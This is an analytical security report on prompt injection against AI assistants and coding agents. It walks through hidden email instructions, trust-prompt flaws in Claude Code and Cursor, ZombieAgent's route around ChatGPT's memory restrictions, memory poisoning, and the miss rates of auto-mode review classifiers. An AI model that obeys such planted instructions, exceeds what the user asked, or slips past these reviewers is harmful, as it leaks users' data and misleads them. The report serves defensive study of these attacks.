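A stricter version keeps the outside text out of the input altogether. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Instructions in an email can't affect an assistant that never reads it. But the user also loses answers that depend on outside mail, which may be most of the assistant's value to someone who deals with suppliers all day.

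Software can also strip hidden text before the model reads a message. Radware recommends this but considers it much less effective against an agent that an attacker has already steered. Stripping hidden text does nothing about EchoLeak's main trick of writing the instructions as normal business text. Apollo Raines, a developer quoted in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), thinks every vendor should strip hidden text but says that each new way of encoding text opens a new hole.

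Salt Labs found a flaw of this kind in Manus, an AI agent that can read its user's Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus detected a hidden instruction in the researchers' first email and warned the owner. The researchers then disguised harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus decoded it, ran it on its server, and warned the owner only afterwards. The company has since fixed the flaw. Detection worked against the simple version, but a warning that comes after the code has run can only help with cleanup.

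Radware prefers to monitor what the agent does and block actions that don't fit the user's original request. In principle this also works when the malicious text is disguised, because it depends on the agent's actions. Radware, which sells protection for agents, gives no figures for how many attacks such monitoring stops or how often it interrupts legitimate work.

### Narrower access

A user can limit the damage by granting access for one task at a time. ShadowLeak needed Gmail and web access in the same research task, so running a mail task without web access and a web task without mail access would have separated the data from the channel used to steal it. The user would then have to combine the two reports themselves.

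A 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 33% to their web browsers. The share who had granted both is at most 33% and may be much lower.

For agents on a developer's machine, Microsoft recommends running the browsing agent under a separate user account, in a container or on a virtual machine, so that it doesn't have the developer's access. It also recommends that sensitive local services require a login and start only programs from an approved list. These measures take effort to set up and slow down quick experiments, which is why AutoGen Studio's defaults were loose. Their advantage is that they don't depend on the model's judgement.

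### What attackers have done so far

There is much less published evidence of real attacks than of demonstrations. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), a French-language post from the security vendor Darktrace, put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful as of 1 May 2026. That count would not include undetected thefts, and ShadowLeak left few traces that a victim could find. However, Darktrace sells email security, so it has little reason to understate the problem.

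The clearest sign that criminals are attempting these attacks came from the security firm Barracuda on 7 October 2026. It analysed phishing emails that carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message, and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that processed the mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and was rated as trusted by the spam filter. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

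Arntz, writing for the security company Malwarebytes on 12 October, explains that a recipient may rightly ignore the email but later ask an assistant to summarise the inbox. If the assistant follows the hidden text, it may describe the message as legitimate or urgent. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to include in its summary a task to change a supplier's payment details to the attacker's.

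These attacks combine zero-click and one-click methods. The recipient doesn't have to open the email for its text to reach the assistant, but the attacker gets nothing until a person opens the attachment or changes the payment details. The injection therefore replaces the attacker's persuasion with a recommendation from a tool that the recipient trusts. The assistant needs only permission to read mail, and because the attack uses no outbound connection, limits on outbound requests would not stop it. Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details, but this helps only if that person checks with the supplier instead of relying on the summary.

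Neither account reports that an assistant obeyed the hidden text or that anyone lost money. Arntz points out that the hidden text may not reach the model, depending on how each tool extracts an email's text.

Hidden characters in an email are also weak evidence of an attack on an assistant. For about three months from 9 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) saw a sharp rise in emails that contained invisible characters. Research on prompt injection had popularised the technique, but when Microsoft's researchers read a sample of the emails, they found no instructions to any assistant. The senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that emails with this pattern, sent from hundreds of disposable finance-themed domains, made up about 96% of the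 flagged volume. A company that counted every such email as an attempt to hijack its assistant would have overestimated the threat many times over. Removing the characters is worthwhile either way, and does little harm because ordinary mail rarely contains them.

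## What a confirmation step stops and what it misses

A confirmation step, such as the human approval Barracuda recommends for payments, adds one user action to an attack. If an assistant asks the user before it sends mail, an attack that arrives by email and steals data by email needs one click instead of none, and an attack that starts with a link needs two instead of one. Zenity Labs' link switched off the forged agent's approvals to avoid this extra step.

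A confirmation step protects only users who can see what they are approving. If the request shows a message's recipient and text, the user can notice a stranger's address, but not if it shows only the tool's name. The request may also be misleading, since *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) found that untrusted content in a project can influence what a coding agent asks permission to do.

The request also has to reach a person before the action takes place. Hossen's agents pressed websites' approval buttons themselves. In 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw (CVE-2025-54135) that let commands run too early. According to Tenable, when the agent added a command to a settings file, Cursor ran it even if the user then rejected the change.

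Some actions never trigger a confirmation request. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. In five of them, with default settings, they ran commands of their choice without any user interaction or approval. They withheld the agents' names while the vendors worked on fixes, so readers can't check which ones have since improved.

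Most of the evidence on confirmations comes from coding agents because they ask for confirmation so often. Developers also use these agents on projects that strangers wrote, so opening or trusting a downloaded project can be the only thing an attacker needs the developer to do.

### Approving a source and approving an action

A user who approves a single action, such as sending one message or running one command, should be approving only that action, but trusting a project folder or installing an extension approves whatever that source does later.

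Some products document trusting a workspace and approving an agent's actions as separate decisions. In CoCo, a desktop agent from the data company Snowflake, workspace trust determines whether the agent runs in a folder at all, and the permission mode determines whether it stops to ask before using tools or editing files. Adding a folder to CoCo's Agent Manager also marks it as trusted, so a user can approve a source while doing something else.

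One approval can cover content added later. IBM's *Workspace trust*, a help page for the coding tool Bob, explains that Bob asks once per folder whether to trust it and remembers the answer. The user can also trust the parent folder, which covers every folder inside it. A developer who keeps all their projects in one folder and trusts that folder would also be trusting a stranger's project downloaded there later.

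A tool server is a program, often running on the user's own computer, that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to Cursor's documentation page *Agent Security*, the user must approve the connection to a tool server and then each call to one of its tools. Approving each call limits how the model can use the server, but it doesn't limit the server itself, which is an ordinary program and can read files or contact the internet as soon as it starts. Someone who installs a tool server in one step therefore gives the larger permission first, and the smaller requests that follow can give them a false sense of control.

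### What Claude Code ran before and after its trust prompt

When a developer starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a downloaded project's folder, it asks whether they trust the project. The project can include its own settings so that everyone on a team works with the same configuration. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in how Claude Code handled those settings. The security firm Check Point reported the flaws to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

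One flaw in Claude Code involved hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Users read in the trust prompt that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and it did ask before running ordinary commands. But it ran the project's hooks as soon as the user accepted the prompt, so users who expected to approve each action had only approved the source. Anthropic completed the fix on 26 August 2025 by making the prompt's warning clearer.

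The other two flaws took effect before the user had answered the trust prompt. A project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, and Claude Code then started them while the prompt was still on the screen. Anthropic fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-59536) on 22 September. Another setting could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's API key, to a server the attacker chose. With that key, the attacker could read and change files that the user's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

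Anthropic fixed the redirection on 28 December, but accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu say that Claude Code now sends nothing until the user accepts the prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) says that Anthropic stopped accepting the setting from project files. Only the change Adversa AI describes would also protect people who accept the prompt without thinking.

The score for CVE-2025-59536 shows that CVSS reveals little about trust prompts. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 8.8 in version 3 and 8.7 in version 4.0. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the victim has to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59536* gives an exploitability of 2.8, the value FIRST's formula produces when a remote attack needs a user action. The scorer apparently counted starting the program as that action. In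 version 3.1, an attack that also needed the user to accept the trust prompt would still have scored 8.8.

In May 2026, Adversa AI reported that a single keypress could still start a project's tool servers in Claude Code. An older prompt had warned that these servers could run code and offered to open the project without them. From version 2.1, the prompt asked only whether the user had created or trusted the project, and said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". "Yes" was selected by default, so pressing Enter started any server pre-approved within the project itself. The server then ran with the user's access to the whole computer.

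The older warning seems to be the one Anthropic added after Check Point's first report. If so, Anthropic fixed the flaw by rewording a prompt, then lost the fix when it rewrote the prompt.

Adversa AI found the same behaviour in three other command-line agents, though their prompts told the user different amounts.

| Agent | Prompt warns about tool servers | Prompt lists the servers | Answer already selected |
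|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Trust |

Companies also run Claude Code on automated build machines, where it checks proposed changes to their software. Nobody is there to answer the confirmation prompt, so Claude Code skips it, and the one-click attack becomes a zero-click attack. Anyone who can propose a change could then reach the passwords and keys on that machine. Adversa AI advises companies to have a person review changes from strangers before running the agent on them.

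### Cursor: a missing prompt and an approval that lasted too long

Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reported that Cursor shipped with workspace trust turned off, so a malicious project could contain a task that ran when someone opened its folder, with no further action from the user. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, blocks such tasks until the user trusts the project, provided workspace trust is on.

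Cursor replied that users could turn on workspace trust and that it would update its security guidance. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* reports that someone had raised the same problem in November 2023 and that a maintainer had given much the same answer. As of September 2026, Cursor still left workspace trust off by default. According to its documentation, the restricted mode for untrusted projects breaks the AI features, and Cursor recommends using a basic text editor for such projects.

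Cursor required users to approve each tool server only once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it tied the approval to the server's name. If someone later changed the command behind that name, Cursor ran the new command without new approval, and ran it again each time the user opened the project. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker had to be able to change files in the shared project or on the user's machine. An attacker could get that access through a colleague's stolen account.

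Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt again. Asking again is a better fix than warning users to approve carefully, because a careful user would also have approved the harmless original.

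*Rug-pull after approval*, a page on a developer's personal site, lists two CVSS 3.1 scores for the flaw: 7.2 from GitHub, on behalf of Cursor, and 8.8 from the NVD. According to the page, the scores differ only in how much access the attacker must already have. For a remote attack that destroys confidentiality, integrity and availability, FIRST's formula gives these two scores only if the attack needs no user action. So it seems that neither scorer counted the approval, probably because the user had approved something harmless before the attack began.

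### Whether consent moves the responsibility

Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report as outside its threat model, the set of dangers it tries to defend against. Its position was that a user who accepts "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to the project's full configuration, including the tool servers. Under this policy, code that runs after the user accepts is expected behavior, but code that runs before is a flaw, and Anthropic fixed two such cases after Check Point reported them.

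There is a decent argument for this rule. Developers have always had to be careful with strangers' projects, because building or testing one usually means running its code. A vendor also has to decide which problems it will fix, and this rule is clear enough that researchers can tell in advance what Anthropic will fix.

Adversa AI accepts that boundary but disputes that users have given informed consent. A reasonable person might think the prompt covers only the files in the folder, but the tool servers can read everything the user can, including passwords stored elsewhere. Anthropic also treats a similar setting more strictly. If a project tries to turn off Claude Code's approval requests, the user sees a second, red warning with "No, exit" already selected. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra protection on one doesn't imply a gap on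 the other.

The dispute is over whether a user can consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. Anthropic's position works as a definition of what counts as a security flaw. It is much less convincing as an account of what the user agreed to, because a vendor can easily supply the missing information. An earlier version of the same prompt did explain it, and Gemini CLI's prompt lists the servers by name.

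Cursor's response makes the user responsible for even more. Someone who opened a folder in Cursor hadn't agreed to anything, and could avoid the danger only if they knew about a setting and turned it on. The recommendation to use a text editor is sound, but it doesn't suit someone who wants the agent's help in deciding whether a project is safe, because they have to trust the project before the agent can help.

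### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not reflect a trend.

These figures don't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests were for harmless commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic thinks most were harmless but many users were clicking by reflex, and points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people often reject a plan they don't think is dangerous when they want the work done differently.

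To test whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, Anthropic paid a research vendor to run a study with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a study environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous.

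Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they were not on their own computers and had nothing of their own to lose. On the other hand, they knew someone was watching, and a real attacker would try to make the command look ordinary. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with automated review, so an independent repetition would be valuable. But more than 85% of the testers approved something clearly dangerous, and only a very large bias could explain that if confirmation requests protected people well.

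Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

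Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The developers volunteered, and the researchers discarded more than half of the 583 submissions, many because they were completed too quickly, so the survey doesn't give reliable rates for developers in general.

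Comparisons within Wu and colleagues' sample are more useful than the totals. Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were hardly more careful about its actions. Of these respondents, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and chance could easily explain the difference. Reviewing code is a separate habit from reviewing actions, and some actions leave no trace in the code.

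Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. It gives little support to the idea that awareness training will fix the problem, though it probably doesn't mean that learning about attacks makes people careless, since keen users may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

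### How much of this is habit

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. About a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time, and people may not notice the change in themselves.

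Each tester in Anthropic's trial saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points. Those who worked through more than 50 requests may have been quicker or less careful to begin with. The early figure is more troubling than the late one, because even at the start about five in six testers approved the command. If fewer requests only made people as alert as they were early in a session, most dangerous commands would still get through. But the testers may have brought their habits from work, in which case a longer rest from constant requests could help more than the trial suggests.

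The other explanation is that people check what they are approving and still can't tell that it's harmful. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although they found the defects far more often in some tasks than in others. Faulty code is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, so the study is more relevant to requests whose danger depends on details the user can't see.

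### What confirmations are still good for

A confirmation step can help a company detect an attack even if most people approve the request. If an attack reached 30 employees and each had a 13.6% chance of refusing, independently of the others, about 26 would approve. But the chance that at least one refused would be 1 − 0.864³⁰, or about 99%. If that person reported the request, the company could block the attack and look for the other victims. This works only if people know whom to tell and report the request instead of just closing the window.

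A person can also check a request against the task they gave. About 67% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task. This check works against many injected instructions, whatever their wording, and some requests, such as OpenClaw's added confirmation, make it easy.

Asking people to approve an action when it comes up may also work better than asking them to set rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules beforehand about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. When people could choose what a rule should do, they mostly chose "ask", which meant they still had to decide at the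 time. Most of the overreach happened with a person's explicit approval, so the experiment supports asking over writing rules but doesn't show that people answer well.

### Asking less often, and about the right things

Too many confirmation requests can lead users to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. Salerno and colleagues recommend that vendors not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

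An agent can ask for confirmation less often if it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't reach the rest of the computer. In the same survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission to a sandboxed agent. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but a lot of work, since someone has to configure each new ability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation.

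Another way is to let the agent do anything the user can undo. Claude Code's automatic mode and Cursor both let agents edit most files in a project without asking, because version control keeps earlier copies that the user can restore. This is mostly sensible, but an edit can have effects that restoring the file won't undo. Cursor therefore asks before the agent changes configuration files, and warns that a program set to reload automatically may run the agent's changes before anyone has read them.

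That leaves requests for actions that are hard to reverse or that send something out. Developers seem to want to be asked about these. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But about 36% often approved access to the internet, external services or connected tools without close review, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. That was the highest share for any kind of action, though these requests matter most for data theft. Salerno and colleagues found that 98% of participants were more willing to grant read-only access. This is reasonable if the worry is damage, but it does little against theft, because an attacker only needs the agent to read the data and then send it.

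A good confirmation prompt for an outbound action would show the destination and the data, because this is the last point at which refusing still prevents the loss. Limits on outbound requests would help keep these prompts rare, since the agent would have to ask only about unapproved destinations. These measures would still miss harm done through an approved destination, or through a change that looks routine, such as new bank details for a supplier.

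Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. This preference doesn't show which arrangement catches more attacks, but a confirmation at the end can't stop an email that the agent sent halfway through.

### Letting software review the actions

Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has used "auto mode" by default for new sessions on several paid plans, though users who had already chosen a default could keep it. In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions, and the user sees a confirmation request only in some cases, such as after the software has blocked three actions in a row.

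As Anthropic describes the design, one component scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the content looks like an injected instruction. A classifier, itself a language model, then checks actions that are not on a list of safe ones. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the outside content or the agent's explanations, so neither can sway it directly towards approval. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

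In Anthropic's trial, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and human testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that auto mode had allowed.

The classifier did worse on harder cases. In an earlier evaluation, it missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though nine misses are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as authorisation. Broad trust prompts have the same problem, because they also stretch a narrow consent to cover more than the user meant. Anthropic concedes that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every command, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes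 to production systems.

Anthropic's other comparisons should be treated with some caution. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model did the grading.

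In a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without any review, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance. The testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them against the current model and its reviewer would probably do better.

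Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because the classifier still misses some attacks, the sandbox and the outbound limits are worth keeping even where it does much better than a tired person.

### Repairing approval of a source

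Automated review covers the agent's actions. In TrustFall, the project's tool servers started when the user accepted the trust prompt, before the agent had issued any command, so a classifier that checks the agent's commands would have had nothing to examine. If a vendor replaced every request to approve an action with automated review, accepting the trust prompt with one keypress would still be as dangerous as before.

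Adversa AI proposes that vendors ask about tool servers in a separate prompt, list what is about to start, and make "no" the default. It also proposes ignoring server-approval settings that come from the project itself, so that a stranger's project can't approve its own servers. This change would help the most, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. Teams that share tool servers through their projects would lose some convenience, since each member would have to approve the servers once.

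Vendors can also make it easier to refuse. IBM's Bob opens an untrusted folder in a restricted mode with some features off, so a developer can refuse trust and still look at the project. In Cursor, users who refuse trust lose the AI features they chose the product for, which gives them a strong reason to accept.

Without waiting for the vendors, administrators can lock Claude Code's tool-server settings on all company machines so that project files can't override them, and can require workspace trust in Cursor. Individual developers can lock their own copy of Claude Code the same way, but they first have to know about the danger and find the setting.

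## What the victim can see, and what remains after the click

With a confirmation prompt, the user at least learns that something is about to happen. The one-click attacks on Copilot showed no such prompt, so a victim could notice them only from other things on the screen, most of which appeared too late to help.

### From the link to the answer

Victims of Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch could have inspected the link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft domain. The attacker's text was in the rest of the address, where codes replace the spaces and many of the symbols. Taler advises users to look out for Microsoft 365 links with long, encoded parameters. This can work for someone who hovers over a link on a computer, but a button or a redirect hides the parameters, and phone users can't hover.

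The victim could read the prompt once the page had loaded, but auto-run had already sent it. Varonis designed Reprompt with this in mind. In a simpler version, users could easily tell which data was leaving, which Varonis lists as a weakness. In the final version, the visible prompt was a puzzle about identifying a bird, which had Copilot put the user's name into a web address. Varonis's server then sent the requests for other personal data. A victim who read the first message would have found it strange and might have noticed the username, but couldn't have learned from it what else the server would ask for.

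SearchLeak was slightly more visible to the victim. According to Taler, the victim could see Copilot "thinking" for a moment, then a response that might look odd. The oddness probably came from the code block that Copilot put around its finished answer. Taler also tells users to report it if Copilot starts searching their email unasked, but that sign appears only seconds before the odd answer.

Closing the tab, as a worried victim probably would, didn't stop Reprompt. Varonis reports the same for CoSnitch's link, even if the victim closed the tab immediately after it loaded. Varonis explains that the user's session stays valid after the chat closes, which accounts for Copilot's continued access but not for why Copilot kept running. The most likely reason is that Copilot runs the conversation on Microsoft's servers and the browser only displays it.

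Closing the tab might have helped against SearchLeak, because the victim's own browser had to request the image. Someone who closed the tab before Copilot wrote the image into its answer should have lost nothing, though Taler doesn't report testing this.

### Who else could notice

Many companies record which sites their computers contact. In SearchLeak, the browser's image request to Bing carried the stolen email title, so a company that recorded full web addresses would have had the title in its logs. But it would have had to decrypt its employees' web traffic to get those addresses, and then pick that image request out from the ordinary ones.

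In Reprompt, CoSnitch and ZombieAgent, the assistant's provider sent the data out, so the victim's company had no outgoing request to record. According to SecurityBrief, Radware warns that an organisation's existing monitoring and logging tools may not register an attack like ZombieAgent.

The company has a better chance of catching the link when it arrives. Taler recommends watching for Copilot Search links that contain web markup or instructions to put data into an image address. This would catch close copies of SearchLeak but might miss attacks like Reprompt, whose opening prompt disguised a similar instruction as a puzzle.

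That leaves the provider, which handles the prompt, the search and the outbound request. Microsoft lets organisations search an audit log of Copilot interactions, for example to check whether someone used a sensitive file in a prompt. An investigator could search this log after an attack, but Copilot would have run the attacker's searches in the employee's session, so the investigator would need some other reason to doubt that the employee had asked for them.

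OpenAI lets its Enterprise customers retrieve time-stamped records of conversations, uploaded files and memories. Companies usually hear about a flaw long after it first became usable, so it matters how long these records remain available. Fivetran has a tool that copies them, but according to its documentation, *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the tool can fetch only the last 30 days of conversation and audit logs. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent 81 days after Radware reported it. A company that started using the tool on the day of the fix could not have retrieved logs from the first 51 of those days.

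Reprompt and CoSnitch target Copilot Personal. An employer has no administrator's view of an employee's Copilot Personal account, even if the employee has connected a work mailbox to it.

### Text that stays after the attack

All of this concerns a single theft, but with persistent memory, one act by the victim can affect every later conversation. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on planting biased content in agents' memories, explains that this works so well because the model receives memory as trusted context, so planted text influences every request that recalls it for as long as the text remains stored.

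Varonis's CoSnitch report included a memory flaw in Copilot Personal that was separate from the auto-run link. The victim had to ask Copilot to summarise the attacker's web page. Copilot fetched the whole page, including text the attacker had styled to be invisible to a person. The model followed a hidden instruction to save something to memory and gave the victim an ordinary summary. In one demonstration, Varonis planted a claim that a known software flaw posed no risk.

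Varonis also says that a prompt in an auto-run link could write to memory, but it demonstrated the memory flaw only with a web page, so fixing the link would not have fixed that flaw. The victim still had to give Copilot the page's address, but it is natural to ask for a summary of a page one hasn't read and doesn't entirely trust.

### Whether a new password removes it

Varonis claims that the planted text survives changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* and a notice from the United Nations University (UNU) repeat the claim, but neither is an independent test. Varonis doesn't describe changing a password and then checking the memory.

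The planted text very probably remains after the victim changes their password and ends all sessions. Those steps lock out someone who has signed in as the victim, but this attacker never signed in. The text is part of the account's data, like a saved contact, which a new password doesn't delete.

Microsoft's documentation for its business assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, supports this. Copilot keeps memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox and retains saved memories until the user deletes them. Deleting the chat that produced a memory doesn't delete the memory. Turning memory off stops Copilot from using the saved text but doesn't remove it, so the text could take effect again if the user turns memory back on. The consumer product that Varonis attacked may store its memories differently, so this is evidence by analogy.

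Varonis's "forever" is an overstatement, because the user can delete the entry. Varonis also says that Copilot never overwrites memories automatically, but a Microsoft help page describes Copilot merging related memories and updating outdated ones. That page covers Copilot for people with Microsoft 365 accounts, so each description could be correct for its own product.

It is less clear whether the August repair helped people whose memory already contained planted text. Microsoft says customers need not do anything to resolve the vulnerability, but this doesn't establish that it searched for entries an attacker might have written earlier. Varonis has seen no sign of real attacks, so there may have been no such entries. Checking Copilot's saved memories takes a minute, and *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a notice from Sri Lanka CERT, the country's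 computer emergency team, sensibly recommends doing it periodically.

### Memory as a way to control the assistant

Varonis's example changed what Copilot told the user. Radware went further with ZombieAgent and used ChatGPT's memory to keep control of it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two ways OpenAI had tried to prevent this. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, so that an attacker's email could not plant a memory. It also refused to open web addresses that an attacker had stored in memory.

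Radware got around both restrictions with instructions in a file, which the user had to share with ChatGPT once. The instructions made ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to read an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and follow the instructions in it. Whenever the user shared sensitive information, ChatGPT was to save it to memory. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using a connector and then memory, but it could still read its memory first and use the Gmail connector afterwards. The stored rules didn't need to contain a web address because the email supplied the addresses.

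ZombieAgent's email attack worked without the victim doing anything with the attacker's material, but the lasting version required the victim to share a file. After that, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat. The attacker could presumably change the task by sending another email with the same subject, without accessing the victim's ChatGPT memory again.

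Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Limits on outbound requests would not prevent this.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's write-up of a conference talk, describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked for a summary. Copilot gave a normal summary, then asked whether the information had been helpful. Answering yes or no led Copilot to store the researcher's text. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password or code into a chat, Copilot displayed a web preview that loaded a font from an address on the researcher's server, and that address contained the secret.

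The question at the end was meant to delay the memory write until the user's next message. The researcher says this trick sometimes defeats a security control and more often gets past the model's guardrails. The software may be more likely to treat a write as something the user wanted if it follows a "yes" from the user.

Microsoft reported fixing these memory writes in December 2025 and the font trick in March 2026. It also reported a 6 December fix for a version in which an uploaded file wrote to the consumer Copilot's memory. That same month, Varonis reported that a web page could do much the same thing, and Microsoft didn't announce a fix for that until August. Varonis gives only the month, so it may have tested before 6 December. If it tested afterwards, Microsoft had blocked instructions from uploaded files but not from web pages.

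### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The memory attacks so far were researchers' demonstrations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were attempting something similar for publicity.

Many websites now have a button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request to summarise the page. Microsoft found that some of these buttons used prompt links with an extra instruction, such as one to remember the company as a trusted source. It calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

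Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies was a security vendor. Besides asking for trust, some prompts tried to store a whole paragraph of sales copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate buttons containing these links, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

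The study counted attempts but doesn't establish how many people clicked the buttons or how often an assistant stored the text. Microsoft says the results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It also doesn't say how many links it examined, so readers can't calculate what share of such buttons carried a hidden instruction. The figure of 31 companies could easily be too low, because it comes from email, while Microsoft describes the buttons as appearing mainly on websites.

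The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the practice in its monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), inflates the number of companies involved by misreporting the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

Microsoft writes both that the links pre-fill a prompt and that the instructions run automatically after the click. Which happens depends on the assistant. If the prompt is only pre-filled, the user can read the request to remember the company before sending it, but someone who only wanted a summary may not read that far.

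### Whether this is an attack or marketing

CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls the technique "currently legal" and notes that legitimate businesses use it. It may not be legal everywhere, since many countries restrict advertising that doesn't identify itself. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing unwanted ads, and to manipulating search results.

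One could argue that this is marketing. The companies are real businesses, they steal nothing, and anyone who looks at the link can see the instruction. Websites have long asked visitors to bookmark them or sign up for a newsletter, and a line in an assistant's memory could seem like a modern equivalent.

The comparison with bookmarking fails because people know when they have bookmarked a site. Here the visitor asks for a summary, and the assistant also records a preference that the visitor never expressed. Later it may recommend the company without mentioning where the preference came from. This meets the ordinary definition of prompt injection, since the user didn't intend the instruction. The advertising motive affects how much harm the injection does, but not how it works. A button labelled "Summarise this page and remember us as a source" would be plain marketing, and presumably far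 fewer people would click it.

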